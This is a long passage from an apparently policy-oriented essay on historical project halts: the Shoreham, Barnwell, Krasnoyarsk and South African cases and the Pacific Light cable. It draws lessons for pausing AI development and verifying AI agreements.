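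By 1995 the state had given LIPA only $15.3 million, as an advance that LIPA had to repay. Closing Shoreham would have seemed almost free to a government that considered only its own budget. But voters saw the cost on their bills, and their anger sustained interest in a public takeover.

LIPA bought LILCO's electricity network in 1998. Newsday, the Long Island newspaper, cites a state analysis that put the price at just over $8 billion in new bonds and existing debt. About $3.2 billion of this, or roughly two-fifths, refinanced older LILCO debt, mostly from Shoreham. The rest covered things like payments to shareholders, the island's power lines and a share in a working nuclear plant upstate.

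Newsday also reported that customers would finish paying for the buyout by the end of 2026. That date comes from the acquisition adjustment in LIPA's accounts, the amount by which the purchase price of the whole utility, not just the reactor, exceeded the net assets LIPA received. LIPA's *Basic Financial Statements and Required Supplementary Information* (2026) schedule the balance to reach zero in October 2026. LIPA's *Quarterly Unaudited Financial Report* (2026) puts the balance at $42.7 million at the end of June, which would have run out in mid-November at the pace of the previous six months. The balance has probably reached zero by now, but the year-end accounts are needed to confirm it.

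Customers may not notice when the entry in LIPA's accounts runs out, because LIPA has to set rates high enough to cover its bond payments, and those will not fall as a result. Harrington (2026), in *LIPA's 2027 budget*, reports that LIPA expects debt payments to rise by $85.8 million next year. The delivery part of the average monthly bill, which excludes the cost of power, would rise from about $103 to $106.

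Electricity customers in Suffolk County, which did the most to stop Shoreham, will certainly keep paying one charge for the plant. Local authorities there had overtaxed it for years, and in 2000 they reached a settlement with LIPA, which borrowed money to give customers $458 million in rebates and credits. Suffolk customers have been repaying that money since 2003 through a surcharge on their bills. LIPA's *Statement of Shoreham Property Tax (SPT) Settlement Factors (Surcharge Factors)* (2025) sets the surcharge at 2.2248% for 2026. Customers in Nassau County don't pay it. LIPA expected the surcharge to last about 25 years, until 2028, but $174.5 million was still outstanding in June. At the recent pace, Suffolk customers will finish repaying it in about 2030, and they will be the last people paying a charge for Shoreham.

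### Why LILCO kept building, and why it stopped

Almost all of the early research on escalation of commitment concerned individuals, such as the business students in Staw's experiment. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) used Shoreham to develop a theory of how organisations escalate. Shoreham looks like an ideal case because the cost rose to about 75 times the original estimate, and LILCO started the reactor in 1985 although both the county and the state opposed it. The New York State Comptroller wrote of the company's "dogged determination to finish the project".

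An ordinary financial motive fits the record at least as well. The money spent on Shoreham was a sunk cost for Long Island as a whole, but not for LILCO, because a utility can recover the cost of a working plant through its rates. Patrick Halpin, a former Suffolk County executive, told News 12 that LILCO wanted the plant running so that it could start recouping what it had spent.

Suppose a hypothetical utility has spent $5 billion on a plant and needs another $0.5 billion to open it. It expects regulators to let it collect $4 billion from customers if the plant opens and $1 billion if it doesn't. Finishing would net $3.5 billion, compared with $1 billion for abandoning it, so the utility will finish the plant even if its managers feel no attachment to it.

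The 1989 agreement removed this incentive by letting LILCO collect the $4.2 billion without opening the plant. Within months the company gave up a reactor it had just won the right to run. Managers who were mainly defending their past judgement would probably have held out longer, even if offered good terms.

This is not a clean test, because LILCO officials said that Shoreham had caused a major shake-up in the company's management, so the people who agreed to sell may not have been the people who chose to build. Research on escalation would also predict an easier exit in that case. The financial explanation is weaker for the 1970s, when LILCO kept acting on new forecasts after several earlier ones had proved wrong. In 1977, the year it had once planned to open the plant, the company thought it could finish by 1980 for more than $1 billion. Continuing made sense if that forecast was right,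 so the mistake was to keep believing the forecasts. Escalation could plausibly explain that mistake, but so could ordinary optimism.

### The case against closing it

Matthew Cordaro, a former senior vice president at LILCO, calls the closure an environmental, energy and economic disaster. He blames it for air pollution and for the loss of the jobs and taxes a working plant would have brought. He also objects to the comparison with Chernobyl, whose reactor had a quite different design and no containment building. Davis adds that Shoreham's reactor would have been only about 30 years old in 2018, when the industry trend was to run reactors for 60. An 820-megawatt plant operating 80% of the time produces about 5.7 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

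The legislature expected rates to rise to pay for construction even if the plant opened, so the whole construction bill should not be counted as part of the mistake of closing it. Closing it added about $1 billion in costs and meant losing the electricity it would have produced. Long Island did not urgently need that electricity. In the 1990s the State Energy Office agreed with LILCO that the island could do without extra capacity until 2005. Until then, the reactor would mainly have reduced the fuel burned at existing oil and gas stations, which would still have been worth a good deal in money and cleaner air.

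The calculation also depends on the chance of a serious accident. Cordaro, who ran LILCO's emergency planning, says the company studied every kind of accident and found that none would have affected the surrounding population. If he was even roughly right, the expected harm was small compared with the value of the finished plant, and by the decision rule it should have run. But he was judging his own work, and by 1985 LILCO had given Long Islanders little reason to trust its estimates. The 1984 poll suggests that most of them preferred to do without the plant, but it was taken five years before they learned how much that would add to their bills.

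## Barnwell: an American reprocessing plant stopped to discourage nuclear weapons

On 7 April 1977 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would indefinitely defer commercial reprocessing, the recovery of uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. The decision left a large private plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, idle. Carter was worried because plutonium can also be used in bombs. He hoped that other countries would hold off on reprocessing if America did, which makes Barnwell the closest of these cases to a unilateral AI pause.

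### A plant one-third paid for

Spent fuel is about 95% uranium, 1% plutonium and 4% highly radioactive waste, according to *Status And Commercial Potential Of The Barnwell Nuclear Fuel Plant* (1984), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress. At a reprocessing plant, machines chop up the fuel rods, nitric acid dissolves the fuel inside them, and a solvent draws out the uranium and plutonium. Ordinary reactors can burn the plutonium once it is mixed with uranium. The plutonium can also start up breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use and, with reprocessing, could get about seventy times as much energy from the same uranium as ordinary reactors do.

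Allied-General Nuclear Services, a company set up by chemical and oil firms, began building a reprocessing plant at Barnwell in 1971. The plant was meant to handle 1,500 tonnes of spent fuel a year, roughly what fifty reactors discharge. The government did not fund construction, but it sold the company the land, gave it access to reprocessing technology and encouraged it to go ahead.

The plant was never completed, though some later accounts say it was. *An Evaluation of Federal Support of the Barnwell Reprocessing Plant* (Staats, 1978) found three of its five main facilities essentially finished: the fuel store, the separation building and a unit that prepared recovered uranium for enrichment. The company never built the other two, which would have turned liquid plutonium and liquid waste into solids. It had invested about $250 million, and the Energy Department estimated that getting the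 plant to run continuously at full capacity would cost another $380 million to $585 million. By cost, Barnwell was 30% to 40% complete, so it is closer to the half-built plant in the worked example than to the finished one.

### Two presidents and a regulator

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Reprocessing then became an issue in the 1976 presidential election. Jimmy Carter promised in September to stop Barnwell until it was needed and safe, and to let it run only on a multinational basis, according to an account by a critic of his policy, published by PBS. On 28 October, five days before the vote, President Gerald Ford announced that reprocessing should not go ahead unless there was sound reason to think the world could overcome the risk of proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons). In a fact sheet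 held by the Ford Library, the White House ranked avoiding proliferation above economic interests.

After winning the election, Carter went further. In his April *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review*, Carter (1977) said that Barnwell would receive "neither Federal encouragement nor funding for its completion as a reprocessing facility". He also kept an embargo on exporting reprocessing equipment and proposed an international study of safer fuel cycles.

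The statement did not make it illegal to run the plant. Allied-General still needed an operating licence from the NRC. It had applied for one in 1973, and the application was already stalled. The NRC's predecessor had decided in 1974 to study the widespread use of plutonium fuel before allowing it, and in 1975 the NRC expanded the study to cover theft and diversion to weapons.

After Carter's announcement, the NRC's chairman asked for the president's views. A White House official replied that ending the study would help Carter's efforts against proliferation. The NRC ended both the study and the licensing proceedings on 23 December 1977, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief For The United States In Opposition* (1988). The NRC asked again in 1980, and the White House answered that reopening the matter would be "inimical to national security". Allied-General did not comment when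 the NRC invited public comments on that answer.

Meanwhile, Congress kept funding the plant. It made the Energy Department spend $13 million on research there in the 1978 budget year, and federal spending had reached about $89 million, including maintenance, by the time the contracts ended in July 1983. The Carter administration objected that the funding would make other countries doubt America's commitment. The objection was reasonable, since a foreign government could see that Congress was paying to keep the option of reprocessing open.

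### What the other reprocessing countries did

According to a press report from that week, Papers Past's *America moves to limit nuclear fuel*, Carter said he had no desire to stop countries such as France and Germany from using the plants they already had, although he would urge them not to sell such plants abroad. But GAO describes a broader hope that other nations would forgo reprocessing themselves. By that standard, the policy failed among America's main allies. GAO gives their capacity in 1982, five years after the announcement, and what they planned.

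| Country | Working capacity, 1982 (tonnes of fuel a year) | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| France | 400 | 1,600 |
| Britain | 400 | 1,600 |
| Japan | 210 | 1,410 |
| West Germany | 35 | 385 |

The four countries together planned to expand almost fivefold, though West Germany had not yet chosen a site for its larger plant.

Britain, France and Germany each had their own reasons to continue reprocessing. According to a declassified American paper published by the National Security Archive, a research group, Britain and France charged Japan and others high prices to reprocess their fuel. The French also believed that breeder reactors were the future, and German regulators and the public thought reprocessing was essential for dealing with nuclear waste.

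The American example was also weak because the United States gave up something it could do without. Carter himself said that the country had plenty of coal and could sustain an economic nuclear programme without reprocessing, but France and Japan could not say the same. Closing Barnwell may even have helped its foreign rivals, which charged $600 to $1,100 per kilogram of spent fuel. Allied-General thought it could do the work for perhaps less than half as much, although taking foreign fuel would have been politically difficult.

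### The dispute over Tokai

Washington had more leverage over Japan than over any other ally. According to a 1980 State Department briefing, *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*, the United States had urged Japan in the late 1960s to build a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo. Japan completed the plant in 1977, just as American policy changed, and needed American consent to reprocess American-origin fuel there. Japan got three-quarters of its energy from Middle Eastern oil states, and Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called the plant a "life and death" issue.

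American negotiators firmly opposed the start-up of Japan's reprocessing plant in April. In June they proposed changing the process so that the plant would never produce pure plutonium, and a joint team spent two weeks comparing fourteen technical alternatives. Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977), in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*, reported that the plausible options would cost from $15 million to $400 million and that none would reliably prevent Japan from diverting plutonium. They recommended letting the plant start as designed with a limited amount of fuel, followed by experiments to keep the plutonium mixed with uranium.

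They also had to explain why Tokai should run when Barnwell could not. They wrote that Barnwell was more than six times as large, that the American reactor programme did not need its plutonium, and that Tokai was "an already completed pilot plant". The Japanese complained that Washington was not placing the same demands on Western Europe.

Ambassador Mike Mansfield warned Carter that blocking the Tokai plant would damage relations with Japan, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003). At the end of August, Carter let the plant run unmodified. Takeda argues in *Changing Japan–U.S. Relationship in the 1970s and Nuclear Power Development* (2010) that Washington compromised because European governments were resisting the new policy and Japan was the only close ally that endorsed the policy's general framework.

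Japan made some concessions in the September agreement. It accepted an initial limit of 99 tonnes on reprocessing American-origin fuel, agreed that using plutonium in ordinary reactors was premature, and promised to consult Washington before any major move towards a second plant. By November 1980 it had reprocessed about 79 tonnes and formed a consortium to build the second plant.

By then, Carter's officials were also looking for a way to resolve their disagreement with Europe. In the National Security Archive's *Nonproliferation Planning Assumptions* (1980), a decision paper from that May, they wrote that they were having difficulty carrying out the policy and wanted to avoid worse relations with key allies.

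### Did restraint achieve anything?

Advocates of reprocessing in the nuclear industry told GAO that the American decision had little influence on other countries. They also said the decision had weakened American influence over how those countries guarded their plutonium, because the United States could not demonstrate its advanced safeguards in a commercial plant.

About thirty countries had nuclear power stations, and opponents of Barnwell feared that those not yet reprocessing would treat an operating American plant as proof that reprocessing was a normal part of nuclear power. Stopping Barnwell also made it easier to restrict reprocessing abroad. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 required countries to get American consent before reprocessing American nuclear exports, a rule that would have been awkward to enforce while Barnwell was separating plutonium by the tonne.

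The United States enforced the rule in some cases. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush stopped the Long Island Power Authority from having slightly used fuel from the Shoreham reactor reprocessed in France, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008). But Western Europe was exempt. Its nuclear agreement with the United States lacked the consent requirement, and from 1980 to 1995 successive presidents signed orders allowing trade to continue anyway. So the rule mainly restricted countries with small nuclear programmes or none.

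A few of those did hold back. South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant in 1976, and France backed out of building one for Pakistan in 1978. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, reviews American efforts in South Korea, Pakistan and Iran, and over a West German sale to Brazil, and concludes that optimism about America's ability to dissuade other countries is misplaced. South Korea dropped its plan before Carter took office, while Barnwell was still under construction, so the American example cannot explain its decision. Pakistan enriched uranium instead and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

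GAO's 1982 survey, which left out the communist countries, found only seven countries outside the United States with reprocessing plants or plans for them. That is weak evidence that the policy worked, because uranium was getting cheaper and most countries with a few reactors had little reason to build such an expensive plant anyway. The American example alone probably persuaded hardly anyone. Washington had more influence through its control over fuel and exports, and restraint at home may have made that control easier to defend, though nobody can say by how much.

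### Reagan lifts the ban

On 8 October 1981 President Ronald Reagan announced that he was "lifting the indefinite ban" on commercial reprocessing. A week later Allied, one of the plant's owners, wrote to the energy secretary that it had concluded reprocessing was commercially impracticable and Barnwell could not go ahead as a private project.

Reagan had removed a political obstacle, but the plant's economics had got much worse. In 1972 officials had expected the United States to have at least 885 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but by 1983 their forecast had fallen to 132. With fewer reactors to fuel, the price of uranium fell from $43 a pound in 1979 to less than $25 in 1983. The engineering firm Bechtel had valued the uranium and plutonium in a kilogram of spent fuel at $340 in 1979. By 1983 its estimate was less than $240, while Allied-General expected to charge $300 to $350 to recover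 them. At full capacity, the charges would have exceeded the value of the recovered material by at least $90 million a year. Allied-General also estimated that it would need to spend another $705 million to make the plant fully operational.

Under the decision rule, the plant was no longer worth finishing even if its plutonium posed no danger. That makes it hard to say how much Carter's decision cost. Most studies before 1980 had found that reprocessing would be profitable, so he gave up something that looked valuable at the time. But if he had allowed construction to continue, the owners might have spent several hundred million dollars more on a plant that lost money.

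Investors also had no reason to trust that the new policy would last, since a later president could reinstate the deferral that Reagan had lifted. Industry representatives told GAO that the government would have to protect investors against future policy changes before anyone built another reprocessing plant. A draft of Reagan's policy, described in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan expected to lift nuclear-recycling curb* (1981), called for the government to buy the plutonium, but the final version only ordered a study of such purchases.

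The plant closed on 31 December 1983. The owners dismissed nearly all the technical staff, sold equipment such as boilers and compressors, and stopped maintenance. As at Zwentendorf, the plant decayed after its owners lost interest, without any formal decision to dismantle it.

### What the owners recovered

Allied-General sued the federal government for $500 million in March 1983, arguing that the government had taken its property without compensation. The Claims Court ruled against the company. It held that the suit was premature because Allied-General had never obtained a final decision on its licence, and that the company had invested knowing that nuclear plants needed a licence.

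In February 1988 an appeals court agreed that the government owed the company nothing. It held that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public, and that the law had always required regulators to consider national security before granting a licence. Officials had encouraged the company to build, but the court dismissed this as "jawboning" and found that officials had never promised a licence. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

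Zwentendorf's owners had also lost because they lacked the final permit. The Long Island Lighting Company did far better at Shoreham, where New York State needed its agreement to close the plant. Allied-General had nothing the federal government needed, so the government could stop Barnwell without compensating the company.

### American policy in 2026

Later presidents proved the investors right to be wary. In 1993 Bill Clinton declared that the United States did not encourage civil use of plutonium. George W. Bush's administration began planning new reprocessing plants in 2006, and Barack Obama's administration halted those plans.

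American policy again favours reprocessing. *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (Larson and Holt, 2025) reports that American nuclear sites hold about 91,000 tonnes of spent fuel and that a House committee has called for commercial reprocessing by 2033. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Energy Department to evaluate reprocessing. The department has since been negotiating with companies to turn surplus government plutonium into reactor fuel (Department of Energy, 2026). *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (Patel, 2026) reported on 3 December that the department had chosen those three states to begin drafting agreements to host nuclear fuel-cycle campuses.

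Two members of South Carolina's nuclear advisory council also want to revive Barnwell. Lee and Little (2025), in *Inspection and Current Status of the Cancelled Barnwell Nuclear Fuel Plant*, found the concrete largely sound and the shielded work cells apparently intact, and thought several hundred workers could refit the building in about two years. Their estimate looks optimistic. They relied on a visual inspection, and they describe the plant as completed and previously licensed for reprocessing, although it never had an operating licence or the facilities for solidifying its waste and plutonium. In 1983, when the equipment was forty years newer, industry representatives expected completion to take eight to ten years. A company that trains police officers now occupies the main building and apparently has about 80 years left on its lease.

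## Krasnoyarsk and South Africa: military programmes dismantled and inspected

Congress debated funding for the Barnwell plant in public, so nobody had to inspect it to find out whether the United States had stopped work there. The Soviet Union and South Africa had each built something in secret and misled other countries about it, so other countries had little reason to believe either one when it said it had stopped. The Soviet Union tore down an enormous, nearly complete radar station in Siberia. South Africa took apart six nuclear bombs and an unfinished seventh, and later let international inspectors examine its uranium accounts.

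### A radar in the wrong place

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. The idea was that if neither country could shield itself, neither could safely strike first. Interceptor missiles can be deployed fairly quickly, but the large radars that a nationwide defence needs take years to build. The negotiators therefore restricted the radars, so that each country could tell well in advance if the other was preparing such a defence.

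The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted radars to warn them of an attack. Article VI(b) of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward. A radar there can detect incoming missiles but is poorly placed to direct a defence of the interior.

The station near Krasnoyarsk was too far inland for an early-warning radar under the treaty, and it faced the wrong way. *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report by the American National Photographic Interpretation Center, puts it about 760 kilometres from the nearest border, facing north-east across eastern Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking satellites, and the treaty allowed satellite-tracking radars anywhere. The photo analysts thought it was for early warning because its antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like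 those of other Soviet early-warning radars. Soviet radars that mainly tracked satellites combined antennas at four angles, from 20 to 80 degrees, to cover the whole sky.

The analysts were right about the station's purpose, but the Soviets chose the site for a more ordinary reason than Washington feared. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) bases its account on a book by two former Soviet experts. The Soviet military wanted warning of attacks from the north-east. A legal site such as Norilsk, in the Arctic, had brutal weather and no infrastructure, so the defence minister and the General Staff chose a cheaper one inland, and eventually lost the station.

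American analysts identified the station in July 1983. Comparing it with similar radars, they estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier. The United States had therefore taken about two years to notice the site, even though one antenna would stand 86 metres high. It still found the station several years before the radar could have operated, which was roughly the early warning the treaty's negotiators had wanted.

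### Four years of smaller offers

The United States accused the Soviet Union of a gross violation later in 1983. Moscow kept saying the radar was for tracking satellites, although its officials knew otherwise. In December 1986 one of them, Vitaly Katayev, wrote in an internal note, later published by the National Security Archive, that the radar contradicted Article VI(b). The following April, *Jane's Defence Weekly* printed a commercial satellite photograph of the station, so people without access to American intelligence could judge for themselves.

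On 5 September 1987 the Soviet government let three American congressmen, with staff and scientists, tour the Krasnoyarsk radar site for four hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reports that they took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete. They found the radar shoddily built, at least two years from completion and unprotected against a nuclear blast, and they concluded that it did not yet violate the ABM Treaty. In *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1987), Reagan told Congress that the visit had changed nothing. He had the better argument, because the treaty restricted where the radar stood and which way it faced, regardless of how well it was built.

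Seven weeks after the visit, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that construction would stop for a year. The Americans could not confirm the halt, and Reagan pointed out that only interior work remained, so a halt would be hard to detect. The date is also uncertain, because the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* puts the halt a year later, in October 1988.

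The Soviet government first tried to trade the Krasnoyarsk radar for American concessions. In the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a paper from November 1987, six senior officials discussed mothballing the radar if the Americans did the same with theirs at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. As a last resort, the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. By July 1988 it had made that offer publicly, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* describes.

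The Soviet complaint about Thule and Fylingdales had some basis. Both stations were outside American territory, and a Soviet negotiator said that none of their radars in 1972 were modern phased arrays. A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically and can follow many objects at once. The Americans replied that the treaty let them modernise existing stations. When the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, suggested sending people to look at Thule, Shultz answered that "what you see is not as important as what we say".

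That exchange comes from the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of September 1988. At the same meeting Shevardnadze proposed turning the Siberian station into an international space research centre, and asked why it should be destroyed if science could use it. Shultz replied that the centre would be easy to convert back. According to another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet side then offered to take down the transmitter antenna but keep its building and the whole receiver, while the Americans wanted both structures removed.

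Later that month, Nitze and Timbie set two conditions in a memo to Shultz, *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*. The site must have no early-warning capability left, and building a forbidden radar there must again take as long as the negotiators had assumed in 1972. The Soviet Union would therefore have to destroy both antennas and the buildings that held them. It could perhaps keep the power supply and support buildings, and the Americans did not mind if it salvaged the electronics. Rebuilding time is also what separates dismantling from mothballing. Washington wanted to rule out a quick return to a working radar and would not settle for a promise about how the Soviet Union would use the station.

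### What the United States held back

The United States also refused to conclude a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons until the radar came down. Gorbachev wanted that treaty, and in September 1989 he wrote to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would take the station down without conditions. Shevardnadze told the Americans privately that it had been an early-warning radar all along. On 23 October he admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament, calling the station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids". He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out, although Katayev's note was by then almost three years old.

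The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported at the end of May that the first evidence of demolition at Krasnoyarsk had appeared only in recent days. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the arms treaty, START, in July 1991, fourteen months after demolition began.

Any threat from the Krasnoyarsk radar was to the United States, so the Soviet government had no reason of its own to consider that harm when deciding whether to keep the radar. The United States gave it a reason by refusing to conclude the START treaty until the radar was dismantled. This worked better than the example Carter had tried to set at Barnwell, because the Americans could withhold something the Soviets wanted.

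Estimates of what the Soviet Union lost are crude. The newspaper *Rabochaya Tribuna* received over a hundred letters about the demolition. *Alternative Uses for Krasnoyarsk Site Suggested* (1991), published by the American government's FBIS, translates some of them. One writer, who had worked with radars for years, said that "hundreds of millions" had gone into the station, presumably in roubles. Another suggested turning it into a centre for studying UFOs, and a construction engineer who called the demolition a crime wanted to house people from the Chernobyl area there.

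Sputnik's *Plugging the Air Defense 'Gorbachev Gap'* (2017), an article from Russian state media, says the Krasnoyarsk station was 90% complete and blames Gorbachev for leaving a gap in Russia's warning system for 28 years. The gap was real, but it is far from certain that the radar would have filled it. A sister station at Sary-Shagan, which was further along than Krasnoyarsk in 1984, was still unfinished when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. If Gorbachev had kept the Krasnoyarsk radar, he might have lost the START treaty and still not had a working radar.

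### Six bombs and part of a seventh

In 1973 or 1974, the South African government decided to build nuclear weapons. American intelligence dated the decision to 1973, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, and F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the programme, dated it to 1974. By 1989 the country had six bombs and had started a seventh. They were gun-type weapons, the simplest kind, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Harris, writing about the secrecy around the programme, calls South Africa the only state to have destroyed its own nuclear arsenal.

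De Klerk told parliament on 24 March 1993 that South Africa's nuclear weapons had been a limited deterrent against a Soviet threat in southern Africa, while Cuban troops were fighting in Angola. By the end of 1989 the Cubans were leaving, Namibia was about to become independent and the Cold War was ending. He said the weapons had become an obstacle to better relations with other countries.

Historians add a motive that de Klerk had less reason to advertise. His white minority government was preparing to negotiate with the African National Congress (ANC), and may not have wanted to leave it a nuclear arsenal. De Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC and ordered the end of the weapons programme in the same month, February 1990. That timing fits both this motive and his own explanation, since a government trying to end its isolation would also have done both at about the same time.

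In the decision rule's terms, the value of keeping the bombs had collapsed. They had no commercial use and no private owners, so de Klerk had no investors to compensate. He could also end the programme without admitting that it had existed, and he kept it secret for three years.

Engineers took the bombs apart during 1990 and 1991. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons, and the treaty did not require it to disclose what it had done before. According to an analysis in the online archive France Génocide Tutsi, Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, later said the government stayed silent because it feared confrontational inspections like those then under way in Iraq, and because political strife at home made the programme difficult to acknowledge.

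Soon after inspectors arrived in 1991, a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal made them suspect a past weapons programme. De Klerk's announcement was therefore less spontaneous than people sometimes remember. According to South African History Online, international scrutiny had made the government's position untenable.

### How inspectors looked for missing uranium

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, had to test whether South Africa's declaration was correct and complete. This meant checking that the uranium on the list was really there and that nothing was missing from the list. Completeness is much harder to check, because inspectors cannot measure material they don't know about.

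They can, however, work out how much of it ought to exist. Natural uranium contains about 0.711% uranium-235, the kind that bombs need. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small amount of product with more uranium-235 and a large amount of waste, called tails, with less. Nothing disappears in the process. If F, P and T are the weights of the feed, product and tails, and f, p and t are the shares of uranium-235 in each, then

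F = P + T and fF = pP + tT.

Replacing T with F − P gives the amount of product the plant should have made:

P = F × (f − t) / (p − t).

Suppose a hypothetical plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium into product containing 90% uranium-235, leaving waste, called tails, containing 0.30%. It should have made 458.2 kilograms of product. If the state declares 458 kilograms and the inspectors find them, the figures match. But if the tails really contained 0.25%, the plant would have made 513.6 kilograms, and the extra 55 or so is about what one gun-type bomb needs. A small error in measuring a large quantity of tails can therefore create an apparent shortage or surplus of enough uranium for a bomb.

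A real plant is harder to account for, because it enriches uranium to different levels over many years and some uranium sticks to the equipment. Inspectors need records from the time to narrow the range of estimates. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), in *Nuclear verification in South Africa*, describe how the IAEA compared old operating records with the accounts and analysed the type and quantity of the material on hand. Checking South Africa's declaration took several months and a great deal of help from the government, which had to open closed plants and find historical records.

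After de Klerk's speech, the IAEA added weapons specialists to the team and widened its task to cover the bomb programme. South Africa invited the agency to every site connected with the programme, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), and gave it thousands of pages of documents. But the government had destroyed many of the programme's records, which made the uranium harder to account for. Destroying a bomb design makes the bomb harder to copy, but destroying other papers along with it removes evidence that the bombs are gone.

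On 19 August 1994 the IAEA confirmed that South Africa had dismantled its six bombs and the partly built seventh. Some doubt remained about the uranium. Heinonen (2014), in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, notes that work to establish whether the country had declared all its low-enriched uranium continued after the IAEA's report of September 1993. Low-enriched uranium cannot make a bomb, but it came from the same feed as the bomb material, so a gap in that declaration would weaken confidence in the rest of the account. No such account can entirely rule out a small hidden stock.

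### Why outsiders believed them

Once the Soviet Union agreed to demolish the radar, the Americans could easily check that it had done so. The radar was thirty storeys high, and a satellite could show whether it was still standing, so the Americans did not have to trust Soviet records or officials. They had not been able to check Gorbachev's halt in construction that way.

Satellites were far less useful in South Africa, because six bombs fit easily inside an ordinary building. Outsiders had to rely on accounts, documents and interviews, most of which came from the government under investigation. The result was believable partly because a false account would have had to match many separate records and measurements. The change of government probably helped too. The ANC took power in May 1994, three months before the IAEA confirmed the dismantling, and had little reason to protect a secret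 that its former enemies had kept from it.

It also helped that the IAEA had been working in South Africa since November 1991, so it could expand an existing inspection after de Klerk's speech without negotiating a new one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends a similar approach for AI, starting with an incomplete system whose gaps governments could close quickly if they found the political will.

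### What dismantling left behind

South Africa's disarmament would have failed the test that Nitze and Timbie set for the radar, which was how long it would take to rebuild. Most of the effort in making a gun-type bomb goes into enriching the uranium, and South Africa kept its enriched uranium, although under inspection. Its bomb designers also still knew how to make the weapons. A later government could therefore have built new bombs faster than its predecessor built the first ones. Inspectors would probably have noticed if the government had taken the uranium, but they could not have prevented it.

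The Krasnoyarsk station stayed demolished after the treaty that required its demolition ended. When the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, Russia became free to put an early-warning radar wherever it liked, and it later built one at Yeniseysk, in the same region as the old station. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2017), a research website, reports that construction of this radar and two others started in 2013 and 2014, and that all three entered full service in December 2017. The replacement therefore took about four years, while the Soviet station was still unfinished after more than six.

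## The Hong Kong branch of the Pacific Light cable

At Krasnoyarsk, the United States insisted that the radar's two antennas and the buildings around them be torn down. Thirty years later, it required only that one branch of the Pacific Light Cable Network, a fibre-optic cable under the Pacific, stay out of use. The cable's American owners could use the branches to Taiwan and the Philippines, but not the branch to Hong Kong, which was already on the seabed.

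The backers of the Pacific Light cable announced in 2016 that they planned to run it nearly 13,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Hong Kong. The cable had six pairs of optical fibres. Google owned one pair, with a branch to Taiwan, and Facebook owned another, with a branch to the Philippines. The other four belonged to Pacific Light Data Communication (PLDC), a Hong Kong company that Dr. Peng, China's fourth-largest telecommunications provider, bought in 2017. The Independent's *Google and Facebook ditch plan to connect Los Angeles to Hong Kong* gives the expected capacity as 120 terabytes a second, but the correct unit is terabits, which are an eighth the size. The later design allowed 24 terabits a second per pair, or 144 in all.

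### Building before the licence

Under a 1921 law, landing and operating an undersea cable in the United States requires a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Google, Facebook and PLDC applied for one in April 2017. The security agencies twice asked the FCC to take the application off its fast track so they could review it. In September 2018, during the review, the companies asked for temporary authority to build, connect and test the American end of the cable.

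The FCC granted permission for 180 days in October 2018 and renewed it three times before the review ended. The FCC's *PLCN STA Grant SCL-S* (2019), the first renewal, includes the companies' argument that delay would be expensive and could threaten the whole project. It also includes their acknowledgement that the FCC could cancel the permission and that granting it would not prejudice the final decision.

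The companies could therefore finish the cable, but at their own risk. They had some reason to think the risk was small, since the FCC had approved New Cross Pacific, a cable between the United States and China, as recently as 2017 (Brown, 2020, *Security Fears Over HK Cable Reveal 'Team Telecom' Priorities*). According to Dr. Peng, the offshore work on Pacific Light was complete by March 2020.

Federal regulators had also allowed tests at Shoreham before deciding on the full licence, and those tests contaminated the reactor, which made it much more expensive to scrap. The temporary permission for the cable let its owners risk more money, but it added little to the cost of abandoning the cable because testing didn't contaminate it.

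### Team Telecom's three grounds

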